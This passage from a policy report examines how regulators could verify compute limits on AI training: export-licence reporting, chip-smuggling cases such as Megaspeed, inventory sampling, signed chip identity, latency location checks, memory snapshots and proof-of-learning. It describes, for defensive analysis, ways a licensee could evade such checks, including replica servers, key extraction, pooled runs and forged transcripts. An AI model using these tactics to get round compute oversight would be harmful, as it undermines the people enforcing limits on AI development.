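The November rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must then report to BIS every month. According to Greenberg Traurig, each report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review.

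BIS can add up these reports to estimate how many chips an exempt company has received in each country. This provides the start of an inventory from the seller, who has less reason than the holder to leave chips out. But the reports need not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not use them to match a delivery to a particular chip in a rack. They also do not cover what happens after delivery, when some chips will fail and the owner may move others. A company that receives its chips under a licence is outside this reporting scheme and would have to supply a similar list under the terms of that licence.

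### What the duties contribute to the proof

The duties in the two rules can be set against the four requirements.

| Duty | Evidence it yields | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports (November) | Product, quantity and date of exempt deliveries in five countries | Complete inventory, in part |
| Ceiling of 50% (January) | Upper bound on licensed supply of one product to China and Macau | Complete inventory, for the country as a whole |
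| Physical security (January) | Description of how the buyer guards the site | Complete inventory, weakly |
| Laboratory test (January) | Speed and bandwidth of sampled chips | None directly; supports the capacity figure |
| Customer checks and user lists (both) | Names and owners of the users | Correct interpretation, as a clue to purpose |
| Limits on passing on weights (January) | Assurance about who receives the models | None; applies after training |
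| Recommender report (November) | Customer, TPP and checks made | Correct interpretation, on the supplier's word |
| Counting linked sites (November) | Capacity open to restricted companies across connected sites | No pooling, in part |

None of the duties in the table requires complete activity records. Parties to an export must keep records of the transaction for five years, but the regulations do not require a data centre to log which jobs ran on which chips, or to commit to such a log in advance. Without activity records, the verifier also has little to interpret and must infer the chips' purpose from who uses them.

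Neither rule requires proof of what anyone trained, nor does the policy statement. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep computing power away from certain companies, because ownership is easier to check than computation. But a licensee could comply with every duty in the table and still have almost no evidence of whether it had kept to a compute limit.

The November rule may change. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and is collecting comments until January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting of linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate the provision of computing capacity at all, since the agency earlier supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access.

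Some evidence about training may come from private contracts instead. Katten advises data centre owners to obtain statements from customers about their intended uses, including model training, and to reserve the right to audit them, although the rule requires neither.

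## Counting the chips and confirming where they are

Delivery records can show how many chips a company bought, but not whether it still has them. The US government has been trying since 2024 to find this out about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in South-East Asia and rents out the computing power. Its largest customer is the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

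### What the visits to Megaspeed found

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia. Some of the Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, and US officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the visit, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

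The Department of Justice (2026) described the next steps in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, a senior executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement gives no result for the check and announces no charges against Megaspeed.

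Nvidia also made its own count, described most fully in *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Nvidia's staff visited 12 facilities, owned by eight companies in three countries, and sent inventory checks to BIS. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia declared that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that the figures left out 50,000 chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia replied in December that it had checked more Megaspeed warehouses and that the missing hardware was there, but would not say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data centre operators said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware. Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips, then the newest generation, in the data centres.

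Fifty thousand chips is more than six times the 7,900 that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. Chips in a warehouse compute nothing, so Nvidia's explanation would be reassuring if a verifier knew how many were there and that they stayed there. Nvidia was not a disinterested counter either, because it profits from the sales.

The case was still open in late November 2026. After two years and several visits, nobody had publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, or that it still had them all. Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. The listing also covers six related companies and cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but it does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed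 Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, which it never had a permit to do, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed says that Singapore closed its investigation earlier in 2026 without acting against it, but UA.News, citing Deutsche Welle, describes that investigation as ongoing.

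### The two directions of a count

An inspector with an inventory needs to make two checks, because each can expose chips that the other would miss. The first is to pick entries from the list and ask to see those chips, which can expose listed chips that the licensee has sold or moved to a secret site. The second is to pick chips in the racks and look them up on the list, which can expose chips that the licensee left off, such as extra ones it bought through a shell company and installed in a declared hall.

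The inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 7,900 of the 100,000 chips in the worked example are missing, each randomly chosen entry has a 7.9% chance of being one of them, and the chance that n chosen chips are all present is 0.921^n. This falls below 10% at n = 28, so 28 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 2,000 chips are missing, it takes 114 checks to have the same chance.

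These small numbers hold only if the licensee cannot predict the choices, present a fake or move chips during the count. If an inspector visits one building on Monday and another on Wednesday, the licensee could truck servers from the first to the second on Tuesday and have them counted twice under different labels. The inspector can prevent this by having colleagues count both buildings at once, or by sealing the first until the second has been counted.

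A chip that is missing from the list and kept at a site nobody visits will escape both counts. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had this weakness. Every chip at the 12 facilities could have matched Nvidia's tabulation while the tabulation was 50,000 chips short. The trade records exposed the gap because they were independent of that tabulation.

### Serial numbers and video

The simplest way to identify a server is to read its serial number, but this proves only that a label with the right number is at the site. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of replica servers, and that surveillance video shows workers loosening the real servers' labels with hair dryers and moving them to the replicas (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer*). One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while the company's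 co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

Reading the serial number off a screen is not much safer, because smugglers have sometimes changed it in the server's operating system, according to a report by The Information summarised in Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*. An inspector can get better evidence by opening a few servers and giving the chips a calculation that a replica could not perform. This takes time and skilled staff, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

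They suggest video walkthroughs as a cheaper option, in which an auditor directs someone at the site and chooses where the camera points. The auditor's control over the camera is essential, though the licensee may still stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that, according to the Super Micro indictment, Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was off-site, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. A live auditor could ask for something difficult to stage, such as having one named server switched off, and watch whether its chips stop responding over the network.

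### Signed identity

That test requires chips whose identity can be verified. The manufacturer can store a different secret key in each chip and keep a register of the matching public keys, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the register. A replica with a genuine label cannot produce a valid signature, and replaying an old signature fails because the number is new each time. Software could check all 100,000 chips this way every day, whereas a visiting inspector could check only a sample.

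A correct answer proves that something holding that chip's key was switched on and connected at that moment. It doesn't show where the chip was or what it was computing. The verifier can't tell apart chips that are in storage, broken, or smuggled and disconnected, because none of them answers. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that didn't answer, with a reason for each. This list also helps inspectors decide what to ask to see on their next visit.

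Checking signed identities also covers only the chips on the list, and a licensee who writes the list could leave some out. If the verifier starts instead from the manufacturer's register of every chip it has made, the licensee cannot do this, but the verifier must then find out who owns each chip.

### Location from response delay

The time a chip takes to respond to a server limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a request and its response cover the distance twice, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald propose measuring these delays from several trusted servers at known locations and having each chip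 sign its responses.

The method can rule locations out more easily than it can confirm them. A signal can't travel faster than light, but a busy network or a roundabout route will delay it. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show whether it is near or far. To show where its chips are, a compliant licensee needs a good connection to a trusted server nearby.

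Delay measurements are also too imprecise to distinguish between two buildings in one city, or between Singapore and the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. They may be good enough for a rule that keeps chips out of China, but they are much less useful for a training limit, since a licensee could move 7,900 chips to an unmonitored hall across town and the delays would hardly change.

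Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method provides little information while chips are being shipped or stored, before anyone has switched them on. It would have revealed nothing about the boxes in Malaysia or the 50,000 chips in Megaspeed's warehouses. A licence could narrow this gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first signed answer, perhaps 90 days after delivery, and inspectors would visit any chips that missed it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination of methods, with delay measurements as a routine check and a video or site inspection when something looks wrong.

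### When the owner controls the device

Signed identity and delay measurement both depend on the secret key never leaving the chip. But the licensee has the chip in its own building and can try to extract the key for as long as it likes, with any equipment it can afford. If it succeeds, an ordinary computer at the approved site can return valid signatures with the right delay while the chip is used in another country.

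The same problem affects claims about what a chip is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading or altering what happens inside it. It can sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. This is useful to a customer who rents a computer and worries about intruders or a curious data centre employee. A licensee under suspicion can do much more than either, because it can open the machine, attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, or disturb the power supply during a security check. Even without such an attack, the statement covers only the protected part, so other work could be running elsewhere in the machine.

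The difficulty of the fraud depends on whether each chip must be attacked separately. If each chip has its own key and the keys can be extracted only one at a time, hiding 7,900 chips takes 7,900 delicate operations, some of which will destroy the chip. A flaw in software that all the chips share could expose every key at once, so a hundred thousand valid signatures are not independent pieces of evidence. The verifier could not detect the forged answers, because they are identical to genuine ones.

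Supporters of attestation can reply that physical attacks leave traces. Before the chips go into service, an inspector can seal each server with a tag or coating that has a random pattern, and photograph the pattern. Nobody should be able to remove the seal and restore the same pattern. On later visits, the inspector picks servers at random, compares their seals with the photographs and looks for marks from probes. A computer impersonating a smuggled chip fails this inspection because the chip isn't there. The sampling arithmetic is the same as before, so checking a few dozen servers may be enough to expose fraud on the scale of a prohibited run. A covert adversary, which wants to keep looking compliant, has good reason to fear these inspections, since an inspector could pick a server that it had opened months earlier.

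The reply is persuasive for a licensee that expects regular visits, but repairs complicate it. If technicians have to open 5% of the servers each year, they will break the seals on 5,000 chips in the example fleet, and a cheat could hide tampering among them. An inspector would have to attend repairs, or the licensee would have to keep every failed chip for examination. An attacker who extracted the keys remotely through a software flaw would break no seals, so the inspector could detect the fraud only by finding that a chip was missing.

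### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By 18 November it had not become law. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that legislators were negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill and expected a final text in December.

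Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the House committee on China, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. The committee text that Rehman quotes supports ZDNet Korea's account. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which it defines to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as software and hardware, so the department could choose audits and leave the chips unchanged.

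Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise. A company that knows the date can remove incriminating equipment beforehand. It could also bring diverted servers back for the audit, so even an honest and thorough count would find none missing.

Whether chipmakers are ready to track location is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not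 respond to MIT Technology Review's questions. Foster's recollection suggests that Nvidia sees no technical obstacle, but it is not evidence that location software would withstand an owner trying to fake a chip's location.

### How many chips have been diverted

There is no official count of smuggled chips, and the published estimates measure different things. In October 2025, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* in The New York Times cited experts who estimated that "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of banned chips had been moved into China.

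The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. Sellers were asking around $489,000 for a rack about the size of a large suitcase. At that price, $1 billion buys about 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips if each rack holds eight, as is common. Nvidia told the newspaper there was no evidence of any diversion.

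The largest figure for a single network is The Information's estimate that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips worth more than $7 billion, as reported in Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026). The figure does not show how many of those chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies diverting any.

Adding these figures could count some chips twice. Prosecutors allege that more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China between April and mid-May 2025, which may overlap with the three months covered by the Financial Times. The estimates range from roughly 16,000 chips in one quarter to several hundred thousand in total. Even the lowest is about twice the 7,900 chips that a prohibited run needs in a year, so a licensee could plausibly find enough outside hardware to pool with its own.

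### Finding a site that nobody declared

A hidden data centre needs chips, electricity, a building and staff, and each of these can give it away.

Chipmakers know how many chips they have produced. If a registry recorded the identity, owner and location of every chip, and owners updated it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one, the verifier could subtract the chips it had located from the total. The remainder would be the most that could be hidden. No such registry exists for the whole market, and far too many chips have no known owner for the verifier to rule out a hidden cluster of 7,900. Sales records are more useful for checking a single licensee, because the verifier can ask suppliers what they delivered to that licensee and compare their answers with the licensee's inventory.

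The comparison fails if the licensee buys through intermediaries that the seller doesn't track. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to New York Times reporting in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia has not explained the shipments. Bloomberg used Malaysian trade records to trace at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 alone. A registry would therefore need entries from resellers and customs offices as well as from the chipmaker. Customs records would still miss chips smuggled out of a country.

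Electricity is harder to do without. At about one kilowatt per chip including cooling, 7,900 H100-class chips draw roughly 8 megawatts and use 69 gigawatt-hours a year. The power company will notice a customer of this size, but may mistake it for a factory. The owner can also split the chips among ten buildings that draw less than a megawatt each, or generate power on site.

Satellite images can show large cooling units and new power lines, but a site with 7,900 chips is probably too small to stand out. Images are more useful when the compute limit is higher, because a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 40,000 chips for a year. Those chips would draw about 40 megawatts and be difficult to hide in one place. Images cannot show whether a large data centre is training a model or serving web pages, so the verifier needs some other reason to ask for access.

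Informants can give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a reason to investigate. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House of Representatives still has to approve the bill. Because the reward is a share of the fines collected, informants may receive little if the violator is a foreign company that never pays.

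Journalists have found people willing to talk without such rewards. Protos describes a documentary, released in August 2025, in which the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus followed chips from American resellers through brokers in South-East Asia to buyers in China. Such tips can lead a verifier to a hidden site, but a lack of tips is weak evidence that no such site exists.

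## Inspecting a random sample of chips for traces of training

A complete count of the chips does not show what they computed. Shavit proposed in 2023 that every chip record the contents of its memory at a few random moments. Inspectors could then draw a conclusion about the whole fleet by examining a small random sample of chips.

### From snapshot to inspection

A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and place one on each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step, so a shard reflects all the training up to that point. Shavit uses it as a fingerprint of the run.

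The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, takes the snapshots. At random moments, on average once every ten days, it briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard to the licensee's storage. It also computes a hash of the shard and saves it in memory that only the firmware can write to. In another version of the design, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only after the server confirms receipt. Either way, the weights stay with the licensee. If the verifier later asks for the shard behind a hash, the licensee has to produce the original, because nothing else will match. The timing has to be unpredictable so that the licensee can't load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

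The verifier can learn very little from a shard alone, not even the size of the whole model. The licensee must therefore also keep a training transcript for each run, including small ones, because nobody can tell from one shard whether it came from a small run or a large one. The transcript consists of the code and settings, the training data in the order the chips processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes, and the licensee has to store the checkpoints until the verifier has finished.

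The verifier picks chips at random from the inventory. An inspector visits them, or the licensee ships them to a neutral site if it doesn't want inspectors in its building. The inspector confirms each serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. The licensee must then match each hash to a training transcript. The verifier checks whether that transcript is genuine and calculates how much computation the training run used. Chips that serve a finished model to customers also hold weights, and Shavit suggests that the licensee could account for snapshots of those weights in a similar way.

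Licensees will not want to hand over their data and weights for this test. Shavit would run it on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The licensee first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the transcript into the cluster. The cluster compares the transcript with the hashes, repeats parts of the training and reports only a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

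### How many chips to inspect

The simplest case is a single inspection at the end of the year, with a trace on every chip that took part. The arithmetic is the same as in the search for missing chips. If a share q of the fleet carries a trace, n randomly chosen chips reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes up 7.9% of the example fleet for a year, so a verifier who inspects 37 chips has a 95% chance of finding a trace. If the licensee could run its chips at their full theoretical speed, the run would take up 3.2% of the fleet and the verifier would need to inspect 93 chips. A larger fleet requires a larger sample because the same run takes up a smaller share of it, even though fleet size does not appear in the formula.

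Shavit's sampling equation allows for two complications: a chip may have taken part without logging a snapshot, and the verifier inspects in regular rounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each round | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of detection | 0.9 |
| H | Compute limit | 10^26 FLOP |
| a | Computation per chip per day, at full speed | 8.64×10^19 FLOP |
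| C | Chips in the fleet | 100,000 |
| T | Days the run takes | 30 |
| T_m | Days between rounds | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

To perform H FLOP in T days, a licensee needs at least H ÷ (aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip is one of them with probability H ÷ (aTC). Snapshots come at random, so the chance that a chip logs none in T_m days is e^(−f·T_m). The chance that one inspected chip took part and also holds a snapshot of the run is therefore

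r = H ÷ (aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

There are T ÷ T_m rounds during the run, with s chips in each, so the verifier misses the run entirely with probability (1 − r)^(s·T/T_m). This must be no more than 1 − p. Solving for s gives

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r)] × (T_m ÷ T).

In the example, H ÷ a is 1.16 million chip-days. A licensee that wants to finish in 30 days needs about 38,600 chips, or 38.6% of the fleet, and each has a 95% chance of logging a snapshot in that time. This makes r about 0.367 and s at least 5.04, so the verifier has to inspect 6 of the 100,000 chips every 30 days, or about 73 a year.

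A slower run would help the licensee only a little. Spreading the same computation over a year would take about 3,200 chips, so each round of inspection would be less likely to include one of them, but there would be about twelve rounds during the run. With 6 chips inspected in each round, the probability of detection would fall from 93.5% for the 30-day run to about 89%. A faster run would be worse for the licensee. The whole fleet could finish in under 12 days, but every chip would have taken part, so inspecting two would expose the run with a probability of 90%.

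The snapshot rate is a compromise between interrupting training less and inspecting fewer chips. When one chip freezes to log a snapshot, the others in the run may have to wait for it, so the licensee would like as few snapshots as possible. But if the chips logged one every 100 days instead of every ten, the verifier would need to inspect 22 chips a month to keep the same probability.

### Why the guarantee begins at twice the limit

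Only snapshots from after the first 10^26 FLOP are evidence of a violation, and a run that barely exceeds the limit produces very few of them. Shavit therefore applies the equation to the second half of a run of 2×10^26 FLOP. Inspecting 6 chips a month gives at least a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from that half.

Halving H to bring the guarantee down to 10^26 FLOP raises the sample to 12 chips a month. The licence would then have to forbid runs above 5×10^25 FLOP, or at least require the licensee to declare them. Otherwise a snapshot taken 6×10^25 FLOP into a run would still be lawful. Shavit doubts that missing a smaller violation would matter much, because models improve only slowly as developers add computation.

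### Small runs and large fleets

Shavit also lists how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for several training runs and fleet sizes, assuming the same 30-day period, snapshot rate and 90% probability. The selection below includes OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and two hypothetical larger versions of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

| Run | FLOP | Fleet of 1,000 | Fleet of 100,000 | Fleet of 10 million |
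|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56×10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9×10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27×10^26 | none given | 60 | 6,020 |

To catch a training run the size of GPT-3 in a fleet of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check almost a quarter of the chips every year. For a run of a little over 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections are enough. Random sampling is therefore practical only if the compute limit is high.

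The figures follow a linear approximation of the equation, which replaces log(1 − r) with −r. The approximation is accurate when the run uses a small part of the fleet, but too high when it uses a large part. For PaLM and 1,000 chips, the exact equation gives about 10 inspections a year instead of 29. For Chinchilla-1T and 100,000 chips, it gives 45 instead of 60. It gives no value to compare with the entry of 7 for Chinchilla-280B, because 1,000 chips would need 115 days for that run and could not finish it in 30. A verifier who relied on the published figures would err on the side of safety by inspecting more chips than necessary.

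### Testing a transcript by repeating part of the training

Finding a snapshot of a prohibited run helps the verifier only if the licensee cannot explain it away with a false transcript. Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much computation as the original, and the result would still be inconclusive because small rounding differences in the hardware make even two honest repetitions diverge.

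Proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model, avoids both problems. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data recorded for that segment, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Drift is small over a short segment, so the two should nearly match. The verifier accepts the segment if the difference is small compared with how much the weights changed between the two checkpoints.

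The sampling formula applies here as well. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, k randomly chosen segments expose at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k, so a verifier who retrains 22 segments has a 90% chance of catching a transcript that is one-tenth fake. The trainer must commit to its checkpoints before learning which segments will be retrained, or it could do honest work only on those segments. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found detection rates that roughly matched the formula. They also tried statistical detectors, which take less computation than retraining, but none could distinguish a genuine run from a forgery that copied its statistics. Only retraining exposed the fraud. Their models had just 100,000 to 500,000 weights, however, while large language models have many billions.

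Researchers have found several ways to fool the original method. In one, the forger claims that training began from weights already close to the final ones, so that a short, harmless run seems to explain the final weights. In another, the forger designs or reorders the training data so that each step pushes the weights in a chosen direction. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks both by requiring the trainer to derive the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then changes the initial weights and the whole order, so the forger cannot tailor the data to a known starting point or order.

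Fixing the starting point also stops a licensee from reporting one long run as several short ones, so Shavit would require every run to start from verifiably random weights. A licence that allows fine-tuning would need an exception, and the licensee would have to attach the transcript of the earlier training so that the verifier can add the two totals.

A forger can also join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, and invent checkpoints in between to disguise the jump in the weights. Choi and colleagues detect this by checking how well each checkpoint predicts the text it was supposedly just trained on. A language model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern. Testing 1% of the data in every segment adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

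The same test cannot detect extra training data that the licensee never declared, because the verifier has no copy to test. Retraining an affected segment reveals the extra data, but if the licensee added a modest amount to only a few segments, random retraining would probably miss them. This is a serious gap for a rule about which data may be used for training. It is less serious for a compute limit, because a licensee would have to add a great deal of data to take a permitted run far over the limit, and random retraining would then probably hit an affected segment.

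A newer method closes much of the gap. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replay a random 1% of the steps. The fingerprint is the hash of a projection, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. Any change that leaves the projection intact has to alter many weights at once. In experiments on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the method reliably detected added data at the levels that earlier work had found sufficient to corrupt a model, and training took up to 19% longer. The fast version relies on a protected program running on the trainer's own machine. It assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption when the licensee has unlimited access to the hardware.

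None of these methods is ready to use in a licence. The repairs by Choi and colleagues do not cover reinforcement learning, in which the trainer cannot set the data in advance because the model generates much of it during training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that their methods need further research before anyone can use them. According to *OVIG* (2026), large training systems also sacrifice exact repeatability for speed, which makes bit-for-bit replay difficult. The verifier must therefore accept small differences, which a forger can try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem.

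A licence also poses a harder problem than an ownership dispute. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop a thief who has only the finished model and wants to forge a proof for less than the real training cost. A licensee that has broken the limit knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a forgery. Shavit sees one advantage for the verifier, which is that the licensee has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use. The verifier can keep some of these tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

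### Chips that no sample can reach

These probabilities apply only to chips that the verifier can sample and whose logs are intact. If the licensee does the whole training run on chips that are missing from the inventory, are exempt from logging or have had their logs erased without a trace, the verifier could inspect every other chip and find nothing.

Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which their firmware can't easily distinguish from training. Universities and small research groups might also find the cost of compliance too high. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the licensee has agreed to have monitored. In the example fleet, exempting 10% of the chips would leave 10,000 unmonitored, more than the 7,900 needed to complete a prohibited run in a year.

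A smaller exemption also makes detection less likely. If 7,000 chips are exempt and the licensee adds 900 monitored ones to complete the run, fewer than 1% of the chips open to inspection carry a trace. Inspecting 37 chips, which gave 95% certainty before, would now find a trace only about 30% of the time. The verifier can compensate for a smaller share by inspecting more chips, but no number of inspections is enough if the run uses only exempt chips.

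A stripped log is easier to notice if the snapshot rate is known. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 5% of working chips will log nothing in a given month, so an empty log for one month is no cause for alarm. Over a year, a working chip should log about 36 or 37 snapshots and will almost never log none. An empty log after a year therefore means that someone interfered with it or that the chip was switched off, and a licensee who claims the chip was off needs separate evidence. If the chip is destroyed, its log is lost too, unless the chip has been sending its hashes to the verifier's server.

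The licensee might also run old firmware that takes no snapshots, then install the logging version shortly before an inspection. Shavit proposes having the chips confirm remotely, well before any inspection, that the logging version is installed, and blocking any return to earlier versions. Physical damage from disabling the logging would expose the licensee as surely as a snapshot would.

### Several owners and one shared run

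Owners can also dilute the evidence by each lending a small share of their chips to a shared run. If 20 licensees with 100,000 chips each supply about 1,930 chips apiece to the 30-day run in the example, an auditor who examines 6 chips at one of these companies has only a 10.5% chance of finding a relevant snapshot. The auditor would need to examine 125 chips at that company for a 90% chance.

If the verifier samples from all owners together, as Shavit proposes, the same 125 chips are enough for all 20 companies, or just over 6 at each, so the companies gain almost nothing by sharing a run. The verifier's work increases only because it now has to cover every owner.

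Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take worldwide to catch training runs of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of completion, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The verifier would have to inspect about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this takes about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 20.2 million chips would double the number of inspectors, but raising the limit to 10^26 FLOP would then cut it by a factor of ten, to fewer than 50. Staffing is therefore a minor obstacle compared with compiling the list of chips to sample from, which has to include every owner's chips.

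### What today's firmware can do

Some of the necessary functions are already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, says that Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys built in at manufacture. The chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature when it starts, and can produce a signed report that a remote party can verify. It also has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed these counters to help find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they are poor evidence if the chip's owner wants to falsify them.

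Chip firmware lacks the snapshot function. It would have to interrupt the chip at random, read the memory and compute the hash on the chip's own processor. It would also need the location of the weights, which varies between training programs. Shavit suggests saving the compiled program with each snapshot so that the verifier can work out the location afterwards. A more intrusive alternative is to let the chip run only programs that a server trusted by the verifier has checked and signed.

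*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now, but lists proof of training, including Shavit's scheme, as still needing research and having no working prototype. It cites an estimate that a related function, tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A licence for chips delivered today could give inspectors access to the data centre, but the chips would hold no snapshots for them to read.

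## Recognising training from a chip's signals

Memory snapshots would need new firmware, but every chip already produces signals that vary with its workload, such as temperature and current draw. If these signals differed reliably between training and inference, a verifier could tell which one a chip was doing without reading the licensee's code or data. Four experiments from 2026 test this idea. Three used real chips, at most eight at a time, and the fourth simulated a whole data centre. None measured a run anywhere near 10^26 FLOP.

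### Two ways to use a signal

A verifier can build a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. The verifier runs many training and inference jobs on its own chips, records the signals, fits the classifier to these labelled examples and applies it to the licensee's chips. The licensee does not have to declare anything. But the classifier may fail on a training job unlike any of the examples, either because the licensee disguised it or because training methods have changed.

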